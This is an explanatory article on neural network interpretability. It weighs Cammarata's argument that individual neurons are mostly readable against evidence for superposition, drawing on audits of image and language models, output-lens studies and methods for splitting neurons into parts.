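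Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for open models. Ameisen and colleagues also built attribution graphs whose nodes were MLP neurons rather than learned features. They set activations below a threshold to zero because stronger ones were easier to interpret. Transcoder features did substantially better than these neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and automated tests of interpretability. Even so, the researchers expected graphs of raw neurons to yield plenty of interesting insights.

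## The case that single neurons are readable after all

The work on learned features rests on the belief that a network's own neurons are too mixed to read. Nick Cammarata helped establish that belief. He and Olah found the car circuit in 2019, he co-wrote *Zoom In*, and he started a project at OpenAI in which GPT-4 tried to explain every neuron of an older language model and mostly failed. On 15 October 2026 he reversed his position in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he describes as informal and a working hypothesis. He now thinks he and much of the field misread the evidence, and that researchers can study most neurons as they are.

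### One way of learning

Superposition, as Cammarata describes it, would mean that networks learn in two ways. While a layer has neurons to spare, training groups related features together. Once the neurons run out, training puts unrelated features on the same neuron because they don't interfere with each other. Many such arrangements would work almost equally well, so a researcher would learn almost nothing about what a neuron does from finding that cats and cars share it. The researcher would first have to separate the layer's features, which is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder.

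Cammarata thinks the first way of learning accounts for nearly everything. In his view, a network short of neurons still groups related things, but more broadly. If so, the things that share a neuron are a clue to its role, and researchers can study the network without first training a second model. In passages that thezvi quotes, he adds that the work should get easier over time, because understanding each neuron limits what the neurons around it can be doing, as in a crossword. He also suggests that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that idea highly speculative.

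Neurons would have a considerable advantage over learned features. A circuit of neurons uses the model's own weights, so it has no reconstruction error, and nobody has to choose a dictionary size. The main drawback is the number of neurons to interpret. According to Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), Cammarata expects AI agents to do much of this work. He also argues that size helps, since larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. One of his examples, which also appears in thezvi, is a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. He says that neurons for feelings and social cues are some of the most common he and his colleagues have found.

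This would also change how researchers look for something like deception. They would map the whole network first and then see which neurons contribute to deceptive behaviour, instead of trying to pick out one broad "deception" concept from a network they otherwise don't understand. Cammarata suspects that deceptive behaviour comes from several smaller mechanisms that a single label would hide.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

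Cammarata's main explanation for why so many neurons seem to have unrelated meanings is recursive generalization: a neuron starts with one pattern and adds related ones, and each addition can become the starting point for another. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". It later came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the finished neuron would find no obvious connection between "iy" and "do it yourself".

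The way training changes a neuron makes this kind of growth plausible. When a higher activation on some input x would reduce the model's error, training adds a small multiple of x to the neuron's weights. Suppose x has just two numbers, the first for the letters "iy" and the second for the topic of home repairs, and the neuron starts with weights (1, 0). The input for "diy" is (1, 1), so the activation is 1, while "do it yourself" is (0, 1) and gives 0. If training strengthens the response to "diy" by adding half of its input, the weights become (1.5, 0.5). The activation for "do it yourself" is now 0.5, although that phrase played no part in the change. If this new response also improves the model's predictions, further training will strengthen it. (The numbers are invented, and a real input has thousands of them.)

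Recursive generalization and superposition make different predictions about how a neuron develops. If Cammarata is right, copies of a model saved during training should show the neuron spreading from one meaning to a neighbouring one. He first proposed this in a subsection of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper he co-wrote, before he had watched any neurons develop. He now says that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find. These too were spreading to adjacent meanings that he considered reasonable.

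Choosing the worst cases makes this a harder test than choosing good ones. But he also judged what counts as adjacent, and a chain with enough links can connect almost any two things. A saved history helps because it shows which links the neuron went through, so the observer doesn't have to invent them afterwards.

Sometimes the inputs that activate a neuron are closely related, but the observer can't see how. Cammarata found a neuron in a large language model that fired mostly on "pr" but also on base64 strings in web addresses and on some Bengali, which seemed to be an arbitrary mixture. When he decoded the web addresses, as thezvi quotes him, they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also suggested a link to "pr". The neuron could detect the base64 strings without decoding them, because any lower-case word that begins with "pr" becomes a string that begins with "cHJ" if the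 encoding starts at the beginning of the word.

Cammarata concludes that neurons often seem polysemantic because the observer hasn't yet found a good explanation for them. The cause may be a poor tool, a poor description based on it, a network that learned badly, or recursive generalization. He also considers superposition a possible cause, but doubts that it explains much.

### The cat-and-car neuron as a V-shape detector

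The best-known polysemantic neuron is InceptionV1's 4e:55. Cammarata had seen its grid of cats and cars hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds wondering what one thing the pictures might have in common. He decided almost immediately that it was a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle.

Any two kinds of picture share something, so a shape common to both would be weak evidence. The neuron's responses to other images are stronger evidence. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that the neuron fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) adds fox faces and V-shaped flames to the images that activate it, and says that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.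 Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* (2026) also mentions the nose of a bullet train.

Nobody who thought of 4e:55 as a neuron for cats and cars would have expected it to respond to flames or the corner of a pool table, whereas "V shape" covers both. The negative cases matter too. If the neuron simply responded to animal faces as well as cars, the dobermann should have excited it. (A dobermann's face is fairly pointed, however, so the neuron must depend on a particular kind of V or on something else as well.)

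The V shape does not explain everything about the neuron. When Olah and colleagues searched for the images that activate it most, they got eyes, whiskers, fur and shiny car fronts, which a pure shape detector would not need. According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share. This claim is more modest, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, still considers several of the essay's neurons polysemantic. But even this claim contradicts Olah and colleagues, who had looked for a shared property and concluded that there was none.

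Cammarata thinks researchers missed such properties because they were looking for nouns. When he is stuck on a neuron, he asks how he would describe it without using groups of nouns. He reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons for a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share, and that as far as he knows, nobody had noticed them. In a passage that Hyperdimensional quotes, he compares neurons to control flow, the parts of a program that determine which instructions run next. On this view, the useful question is what a neuron lets through and keeps out.

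The new reading also makes the neuron's connections easier to interpret. A single weight from 4e:55 to a later vehicle neuron is hard to interpret if it covers two unrelated objects, but not if it covers a shape that both can have. Suppose the V-shape neuron has an activation of 1 for a cat's face and for the front of a car, and a headlight neuron has an activation of 1 only for the car. A vehicle neuron that computes ReLU(V shape + headlights − 1) then outputs 1 for the car and 0 for the cat. The weight from the V-shape neuron makes sense by itself, as one of two pieces of evidence for a car.

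### The car circuit

In the circuit that gave superposition its name, InceptionV1's car detector seemed to spread its signal over a number of dog neurons. Olah and colleagues supposed that later neurons could recover the car from a combination of these, much as ReLU(terrier + poodle − 1) did in the simplified example. That formula has the same form as the one for the vehicle neuron, but its parts have a different meaning. In ordinary composition, each part is true of the car on its own, whereas in superposition a terrier neuron's response to a car is a tolerable error, and only the combination represents the car.

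Cammarata makes two points against the original interpretation. He says nothing later in the network reads the combination, so the car was not hidden there for later use. He also says this was the only such circuit he ever saw and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second. If many of the supposed dog neurons are really pose neurons, it is no surprise that a car detector excites them.

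The first point matters more, and others can check it because InceptionV1's weights are public and the claim concerns a few identifiable connections. The second is weaker. Researchers have found no further examples, but they may have stopped looking once they had sparse autoencoders.

### The last layer of InceptionV1

One neuron and one circuit could be exceptions. A bigger obstacle to reading InceptionV1 neuron by neuron was its last layer, where the original researchers found almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata argues that problems with the network's architecture made the later layers overflow, and that weak interpretability tools made the result look even more incoherent than it was.

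InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and designers have since found better ways to help deep layers learn. The best known are residual connections, which let a layer add to its input instead of replacing it. Cammarata reports that ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change to the model's size or training data, make 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also finds the rest of the network broadly readable, and calls it the first non-trivial neural network he feels he mostly understands.

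The result is striking because the improved network is no larger than the old one and learns from the same photographs. Any shortage of neurons, the supposed cause of superposition, should therefore be about as severe as before. If that shortage had made the old network's neurons hard to read, the new network's neurons should be hard to read too. A defender of superposition could reply that the new design moved the overlapping features to another part of the network, but that is harder to maintain if the other layers are also readable.

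However, the last layer is an unusual place to test this. It has 1,024 neurons and the network chooses among 1,000 categories, so each category could have its own neuron. This partly supports Cammarata, because a shortage of neurons was never an obvious explanation for the disorder in that layer. But a language model has no comparably short list of things to represent, so we can't infer from this result how a language model represents them when neurons are scarce.

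Changing the size of the network is a better test of scarcity. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly readable. In a small version, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in a larger one, separate neurons respond to specific kinds. The small networks therefore merged similar categories instead of packing unrelated ones together.

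The basic toy models of superposition gave little reason to merge features. In the example of three features and two neurons, with each feature on in a tenth of inputs, packing gave a mean squared error of about 0.017. If neuron 1 instead responds to A and B alike, and neuron 2 to C, the error is 0.09, no better than dropping a feature altogether, because whenever exactly one of A and B is on, the network can only guess that each is half present. But this calculation treats mistaking A for B as being as serious as any other mistake. If A and B are two models of car, and the later layers mostly depend on whether there is a car at all, sharing a neuron does little harm. Photographs contain many similarities of this kind, which the independent features in the toy models lack.

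### Audits of two language models

The evidence so far comes mostly from a single image classifier, and Cammarata wants to draw conclusions about language models. He and his colleagues at Goodfire audited Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba with about 1.6 million MLP neurons. They counted each neuron's positive and negative poles separately and asked how many jobs each pole has. Cammarata gives these preliminary estimates:

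- Roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7 per cent have two related jobs.
- About 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

Even the last group would contain between 65,000 and 130,000 poles. Cammarata reports similar results for other models, including Kimi K3, which is far larger, and promises details in a companion paper. He also says it makes little difference whether a model is dense, where every token passes through all of its neurons, or a mixture of experts, where each token passes through only some of them.

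These percentages depend heavily on how one treats weak activations. Cammarata's "Titanic" neuron responds most strongly to the ship, but it also responds more weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. A "Trump" neuron responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. Counting the weak activations gives each neuron several related subjects instead of one.

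The same neuron may seem clean or mixed depending on which activations count as strong. Suppose a neuron's highest activation is 10, and it fires on 1,000 tokens, 20 of them with an activation above 5. A cutoff at half the maximum selects those 20 tokens. Taking the top tenth selects 100 tokens, 80 of which are too weak to pass the first cutoff. Cammarata prefers to judge each neuron by its own range of activation rather than apply a single standard to all of them.

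Superposition would also be easiest to miss in weak activations, as it was in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Cammarata answers that looking at a neuron's weaker activations mostly adds related things and seldom makes the neuron illegible. If he is right, the choice of threshold affects how many functions a neuron seems to have more than whether anyone can understand it. For strong activations in the sets he examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures, but he warns that these samples were small.

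Mistakes in the tools can push the figures the other way. The Titanic neuron often responded because the next word would be "boat", but one tool used only the preceding words, so the neuron seemed to have unrelated functions. Cammarata says that when he and his colleagues look at apparently unrelated functions in depth, they almost always find something of this kind. He treats the overall score as a rough guide and included it partly because early readers of the essay felt lost without a number.

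The second audit covered GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. Cammarata used modern AI tools to study a random sample of 500 neurons and found that about 70 per cent had just one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. With a sample of that size, chance would move the figure by only about 4 percentage points in either direction. The judgement of what counts as one meaning probably affects the figure a good deal more.

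### Comparison with the 2023 explanations

In an earlier project, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had also studied GPT-2 XL, setting out to explain all of its neurons automatically. As The Decoder describes the procedure, GPT-4 read texts marked with a neuron's activations and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to simulate how the neuron would respond, and the researchers scored how well the simulation matched the real activations.

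OpenAI said in its announcement that the vast majority of explanations scored badly. Just over 1,000 neurons, or about a third of 1 per cent, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, which meant that according to GPT-4 it accounted for most of the behaviour at the neuron's strongest activations. By the project's most lenient measure, which Cammarata cites in his essay, about 1.7 per cent of the neurons, or some 5,200, were interpretable.

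This 1.7 per cent and the 90 per cent for Qwen3-32B measure different things, and thezvi warns against reading the difference as a like-for-like improvement. The two figures therefore don't show that neurons have become about fifty times more readable.

| Study | Model | Unit | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | Explanation scores at least 0.8 | About 0.3% |
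| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | Interpretable by the project's most generous measure | About 1.7% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Pole | One main job, often with related offshoots | About 90% |

The 2023 score rates an explanation, so even a neuron with a simple role gets a low score if the explanation is bad. Descriptions of 4e:55 could be scored in a similar way, by the correlation between predicted and real activations. Suppose the neuron's activation is 8 for a cat's face and the front of a car, and 0 for a dobermann and a snail's shell. The description "cats" predicts 8, 0, 0 and 0, for a correlation of 0.58. "V shapes" predicts all four values correctly, which raises the correlation to 1 without any change in the neuron.

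Results from 2023 suggested that the explanations were part of the problem. OpenAI reported that scores rose when GPT-4 used counterexamples to revise its explanations, and that more capable models wrote better explanations, although even GPT-4 did worse than people. It also said that a neuron might represent a single concept that people have no word for. But the method worked less well on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to explain. This is hard to reconcile with Cammarata's claim that larger models have neurons that are easier to recognise, unless better tools have removed the difficulty.

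The audits are an easier test than explanation scoring in one respect. A person or an AI tool only has to see what a neuron's examples have in common to say that it has one main job. An explanation that scores well must also predict how active the neuron will be on each word, and "voyages" might be a fair summary of a neuron without doing that. Even the standard for a good score in 2023 was not very demanding. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons by checking whether each neuron fires on all the texts that refer to the concept and on no others, and whether it has the causal role that the explanation implies. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and little or no causal effect, so a label that makes sense to a reader can fail both tests.

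Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the figure for Qwen3-32B. A neuron that responds to legal terms when its activation is positive and to recipes when it is negative can be counted as one mixed neuron or as two clean poles. If 90 per cent of poles have one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 per cent of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs may be unrelated. The distinction matters much less for GPT-2 XL, whose activation function never goes far below zero.

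The comparison within GPT-2 XL is more informative because the model has not changed since 2023. The rise from 1.7 to about 70 per cent therefore can't be due to better architectures or larger networks. It must come from better tools, a more lenient standard, or both. Scoring the new descriptions of those 500 neurons by the 2023 procedure would show how much each contributed.

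## Are a neuron's several meanings related or unrelated?

Scoring the new descriptions would show how well they predict activations, but not whether a neuron with a three-part description has one meaning or three. Both sides accept that neurons respond to varied inputs but disagree about why. Cammarata thinks the inputs nearly always share a single similarity that the network can use, whereas under superposition any similarity is a coincidence.

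They also disagree about how loose a description can be before the claim that a neuron has one meaning no longer rules anything out. According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and says several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

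### When several meanings count as one

Two people could agree on everything that activates a neuron and still count its meanings differently. If the neuron that grew from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself" still responds to the "iy" in "Riyadh", only "diy" connects Riyadh to home repairs. Someone who expects all of a neuron's inputs to share a property would count at least two meanings, while Cammarata would count one meaning that spread. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata recommends treating the two or three meanings of such a neuron as a single group.

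Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on choices like this, such as whether to lump together closely related idioms in two languages. He thinks these choices matter little, because why things share a neuron is more important. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to refute arbitrary packing. It is a weaker defence of the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one main job, because every neuron would meet a loose enough standard.

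One neuron in the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. It is hard to find a description that covers all four without being too broad. "Text with conventions of its own", for example, also describes recipes, poems and contracts.

Suppose, for illustration, that this neuron fires on 40 of 1,000 passages. The four-part list matches 50 passages, including all 40, so the neuron fires on 80 per cent of the passages it matches. "Text with conventions of its own" matches 400 passages, also including all 40, so the neuron fires on only 10 per cent of them. This looser description covers everything that activates the neuron but barely predicts when it will fire. A unifying description therefore has to include what activates the neuron and exclude most of what doesn't.

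### Inputs that could prove a description wrong

The best reply to the objection that a shared property is too loose is that a real one makes predictions that a list of meanings doesn't. In a comment on the post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a reader imagines people with no concept of entropy studying a meter that measures it. The reading goes up when a system gets warmer, but also when two separate gases mix, so they conclude that the meter is polysemantic.

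If these people suspected that the reading tracked a single quantity, they could look for a case where that quantity changes but nothing on their list happens. When a gas expands into an empty chamber, its temperature hardly changes and it mixes with nothing, but its entropy rises. The reading should therefore rise if it tracks entropy, but stay the same if it tracks only warming or mixing.

The idea that the cat-and-car neuron responds to V shapes has some support of this kind, since the neuron also responds to flames and pool tables. But examples found after choosing a description are weaker evidence than examples the description predicted, because someone searching thousands of photographs will find some that fit almost any idea. In a fair test, one person would write the final description and then, preferably, a different person would choose the inputs.

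Some of those inputs should be chosen to try to prove the description wrong. For the V shape, these could be a plain V with no animal or vehicle, and a cat or car with no V. The second kind is more informative. If a cat with a rounded outline excites the neuron as much as one with a pointed outline, the neuron responds to cats, and the V shape is at most part of the explanation. The examples in the press reports include no such picture. For the "diy" neuron, the equivalent inputs would be "Riyadh", which contains the same letters, and "home-made", which has a similar meaning.

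The test also needs random inputs from every level of activation, to show how often the neuron fires for reasons the description doesn't cover.

### What a neuron writes

All of this concerns what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the model's output. They did the work in Anthropic's Fellows programme and published it in November, about five weeks after Cammarata's essay.

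To find out what a neuron's output vector w means, researchers use a lens, a method for translating a vector into tokens. The simplest lens multiplies w by the unembedding matrix U, which the model uses to turn the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token:

z = wU

The neuron promotes the tokens with the highest values in z when its activation is positive, and those with the lowest values when its activation is negative. This lens leaves out what later layers do with the vector, so it tends to work better near the end of the model.

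Shone and Dunlap used a different technique, the J-lens, which is probably the one that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. That technique identifies the concepts a model is ready to put into words at a given point in its processing. Shone and Dunlap then tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

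One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which adds "John" when a prompt is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects share only the name, so the neuron looks mixed to someone who studies its inputs but appears to have one simple function to someone who studies its output. Its automatically written description, which is based on when the neuron activates, doesn't mention John.

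This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds a multiple of −w. A researcher who put w through the lens without checking the sign would see the tokens that the neuron suppresses.

Whether "John" counts as a meaning is again debatable. But a researcher can use that label to predict what changing the neuron will do, which isn't possible with "software and scripture". Cammarata's Titanic neuron is similar, as it often fires because "boat" comes next. In both cases, inputs that seem unrelated are followed by the same word.

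### Two concepts at once, and two concepts ever

Shone and Dunlap's main finding is that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not mean that 99 per cent of neurons have only one meaning.

A neuron might fire on 500 passages about software and 500 about the Bible, and add "John" every time. It responds to two unrelated subjects but never adds two concepts at once. A gated neuron might be positive on legal texts, where it promotes "court", and negative on recipes, where it promotes "salt". Over a long enough text it adds both, but never together, because w and −w can't both enter the stream on the same token. Neither neuron would count towards the 1 per cent, however many unrelated inputs activate it.

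The result is stronger evidence about outputs. Since w never changes, a neuron adds the same mixture whenever its activation has a given sign, and only the amount varies. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on. If one sign of w promoted both "court" and "salt", the neuron would promote both whenever its activation had that sign. The low rate suggests that the output of a typical pole contains one concept, or a few related ones.

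Superposition should produce more mixing than this. In the triangle of three features in two neurons, the negative pole of neuron 1 adds 0.25 to the readings for both B and C whenever B or C is active alone. Other neurons must cancel the unwanted part. If language models relied heavily on this arrangement, Shone and Dunlap should often have seen a neuron add one useful concept along with an unrelated one.

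The 1 per cent is a share of cases, not of neurons, so the share of neurons that mix concepts could be higher if those neurons seldom fire. The J-lens may also miss some of what a neuron adds. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe the concepts the J-lens finds as a privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. If the lens shows only concepts that the model could put into words, it would show only "John" for a neuron that adds "John" together with a signal that no word expresses.

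The second finding is that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier studies had suggested that representations change from one layer to the next. If so, a neuron's output could have several meanings, because it stays in the residual stream, where many later layers can read it. A vector from layer 10 might mean "John" at layer 11 and something else at layer 25. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons write in an approximately fixed basis, so in most layers a researcher can describe an output without specifying which later layer will read it.

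Third, researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, which agrees with earlier evidence that models spread facts over many neurons. However, these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and Shone and Dunlap conclude that the model recalls facts through several paths that people can interpret.

Superposition is compatible with a fact being spread over many neurons, but it fits less well with those neurons having readable labels. In the original interpretation of the car circuit, the network stored the car feature in neurons that were mainly for dogs. The equivalent here would be a fact about a capital city that depended on neurons for cookery and football. But the selection method explains some of the agreement between the labels and the fact. Shone and Dunlap looked at neurons that matter to a particular answer, and many such neurons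 will promote that answer or something close to it. Those neurons could still serve unrelated purposes elsewhere.

### Earlier evidence for mixture

Many observations led researchers to believe that neurons mix several meanings. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a small language model each responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse probes on several Pythia models and found that many neurons were polysemantic.

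A probe is a classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the text has some property, such as being in French. A sparse probe is limited to a few neurons, or even just one. Suppose neuron 1 has an activation of 1 on both French and computer code, and neuron 2 has an activation of 1 on code alone. A probe that uses only neuron 1 will misclassify code as French. A probe that subtracts neuron 2's activation from neuron 1's gets 1 for French and 0 for code, so it can distinguish them.

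This is good evidence that neuron 1 is not a French neuron. But the probes would give the same results whether French and code were an arbitrary pair or neuron 1 detected something they share, such as words that are rare in English prose. A probe can only test for properties that researchers choose. If they choose mostly kinds of object, a neuron that detects a shape or a pose will seem to respond to several of them. Sparse probing can therefore show that a neuron responds to more than one named property, but not why.

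### Splitting a neuron's weights

Two methods from 2026 divide neurons into parts. The first, ROTATE, works directly on the weights and doesn't need any text to find the parts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, start from the observation that neurons with one clear concept tend to promote a small set of tokens strongly and leave the rest alone. Statisticians measure this kind of pattern by kurtosis:

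K = average of (z − μ)⁴ / σ⁴

Here z is a token's value under the simple lens, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these values over the vocabulary. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, a vector that gives ten tokens a value of 1 and the others 0 has a kurtosis of about 98. If it gives twenty tokens a value of 1, the kurtosis falls to about 48.

Avrahamy and colleagues checked this measure against neurons that other researchers had already linked to single concepts. The median neuron in this group had higher kurtosis than 90 per cent of random neurons in one model and 95 per cent in another.

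ROTATE turns the neuron's weight vector w into a new vector v, and adjusts v to minimise

−λ log(1 + K) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The first term rewards high kurtosis. The second keeps v close to w, because the method could otherwise find directions unrelated to the neuron. After finding a v, which the researchers call a vocabulary channel, the method masks the tokens that contributed most and starts again. The researchers ran 50 rounds on each weight vector.

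They tested the channels on 100 random neurons from each of two layers in both Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A language model described each channel and wrote 40 texts that matched the description and 40 that did not. A channel passed if the matching texts activated the neuron significantly more than the others. Channels passed 71 and 58 per cent of the time in the two Llama layers, and 46 and 47 per cent in the two Gemma layers. Features from sparse autoencoders passed between 33 and 49 per cent of the time, and the random baseline between 17 and 25 per cent.

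The researchers also removed single channels from the weights:

w′ = w − (w·v)v

This selectively suppressed the neuron's response to the matching examples. A single description of the neuron, made by combining the channel descriptions, won two to three times as often as the best descriptions based on activations alone. A short label for the examples that activate a neuron most strongly therefore leaves out much of what the neuron does.

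These results don't show that the parts are unrelated. Kurtosis depends on how many tokens a vector promotes and how strongly, not on what they mean. If ten of the twenty tokens in the example are about ships, the kurtosis is 48 whether the other ten are about steam engines or salad, so ROTATE's objective favors separating the two groups just as much in both cases. The ablation has a similar limitation. Even texts on related topics, such as ships and steam engines, give the neuron somewhat different inputs, so removing the part of w that responds to one can leave much of the response to the other. The number of channels isn't a count of meanings either, because the researchers chose the number of rounds and the masking steers each round toward new tokens.

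The results are also compatible with Shone and Dunlap's, even though both studies examined the same model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A vector with one strong component and many faint ones adds one main concept to the stream, but a method that searches 50 times will also find some of the faint ones. A neuron's input weights can also have many parts when its output has one, as the "John" neuron suggests.

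### Splitting a neuron's descriptions

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write broad explanations of the passages that activate a neuron most. The system then splits those explanations into single conditions and groups conditions with similar wording. Finally, it revises one explanation from each group up to five times to make it predict the neuron's activations better.

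The average neuron had between 2.2 and 2.5 groups in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B, and between 4.5 and 5.5 in Llama 3.1 8B. But Liu and colleagues studied the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often, and these are likely to respond to a wider range of inputs than a typical neuron. The count also depends on wording. The second step's instructions were to split any description that contains several contexts, so "the # symbol in comments" and "the start of a comment line" can become separate conditions even though they often describe the same place.

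The table shows examples that Liu and colleagues use to illustrate mixed neurons, all from layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. The last column gives one possible answer to what the components share and is not from their study.

| Neuron | Components that NeuronScope found | Possible common subject |
|---|---|---|
| 12085 | The name "Rolla"; towns known for an institution or event; towns anywhere | Names of towns |
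| 10873 | Distinctive parts of domain names; brand names made of joined words; joined words in programming | Words written without a space between them |
| 8893 | The # of a comment; the + that marks an added line; unfinished code; faulty code | Symbols and breaks in computer code |
| 2941 | Common words with altered spelling; irregular strings of letters; unusual runs of vowels or consonants | Odd spelling |

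These components seem much more closely related than cats and cars. A description narrower than "towns" may even cover most of the evidence for neuron 12085. An older automated description of the neuron lists Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla, Cookeville, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono, all of which are American university towns. If the neuron detects American university towns, it should fire for Ames, the home of Iowa State University, and respond less to a town of similar size without a university. If it detects towns anywhere in the world, which is NeuronScope's broadest component, there should be no difference.

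The scores also don't show that several descriptions predict a neuron better than one. The experiment compared NeuronScope with and without its final revisions, using the same groups in both versions. Revision raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10, to between 0.39 and 0.66. This supports revising explanations, but it provides little evidence about whether a neuron's meanings are related.

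### What would decide the matter

We still need to test whether a neuron's meanings are more closely related than we would expect by chance. Counting parts doesn't settle the question, because related meanings also have parts, and neither does naming a common subject, because people can usually think of one.

One comparison would use mixtures that researchers made themselves. They could take the examples that activate two randomly chosen neurons, merge them into a single list and slip these lists in among the real ones. The people or AI tools that judge whether a neuron has one main job wouldn't know which were which. If a proportion s of real neurons have one meaning, and the judges recognise all of these but also find one meaning in a proportion f of arbitrary mixtures, then

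share judged to have one meaning = s + (1 − s)f

Suppose the judges find one meaning in 90 per cent of real neurons. If they also find one meaning in 10 per cent of the mixtures, the true share of neurons with one meaning is about 89 per cent. If they find one in 80 per cent of the mixtures, the true share is only 50 per cent. This correction would answer Nanda's objection because f, the share of mixtures that fool the judges, measures how loose the definition is.

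Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), uses random directions as baselines. These are a useful check, especially because one early study of image models found single neurons no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. But a random direction mixes every neuron in the layer, so it should be easier to recognise as a mixture than a unit with two clear, unrelated meanings is.

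A second comparison would test Cammarata's claim that when meanings share a neuron, the network represents them similarly. People are poor judges of this, as the "pr" neuron showed, but researchers can compare the vectors that the neuron receives. Equal activations don't show that these vectors are similar. For example, a plain neuron with input weights (0.71, 0.71) has an activation of 0.71 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), although these inputs are perpendicular and so have a cosine similarity of 0. The inputs (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) also produce equal activations, but their cosine similarity is 0.8. For each neuron with several meanings, researchers could average the inputs for each meaning, compute the similarity between each pair of averages, and compare it with the similarity for pairs of meanings taken from different neurons in the same layer.

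Arbitrary packing predicts little difference in similarity between the two sets of pairs. It may even predict less similarity within neurons, because the features that overlapped in toy networks of superposition tended to be ones that never occur together. Cammarata's account predicts more similarity within neurons, at least between a meaning and the one it grew from. Researchers could use copies of the model saved during training to identify those meanings, then check whether each new meaning was closer to the neuron's existing ones than were other meanings the layer learned at the same stage.

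The two ends of a chain might be no more alike than a random pair, even if every step between them was short. Cammarata would then be right about how the neuron developed, and Nanda would be justified in calling the finished neuron polysemantic. If the steps were no shorter than expected by chance, recursive generalization would be the wrong explanation for those neurons, however good the descriptions seemed.

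## Are learned features in the network or made by the method?

A sparse autoencoder gets a low training loss by reconstructing activations accurately from a few active elements. That loss doesn't measure what the network does with the activations, so it can be low whether the learned features are properties the network computes with or just a compact way to describe the activations. Similarly, a compression program can reconstruct a novel exactly from recurring strings such as "ing the", even though the author didn't compose the novel from those strings.

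The second main disagreement between supporters of neurons and supporters of learned features is over whether the features in a dictionary are units of the network or are created by the method. A neuron is part of the network however we interpret it, but we need evidence that a learned feature is too.

### Features from networks that have learned nothing

One check is to apply the method to a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the Pythia models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of each trained model and of three random versions:

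- the model as it was before training
- the model with every weight matrix redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of the trained one
- the same, but with the trained vectors for the input and output tokens left in place

They also included a control that should fail. In it, the network had its trained weights but received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so the word "cat" had a different vector every time it appeared.

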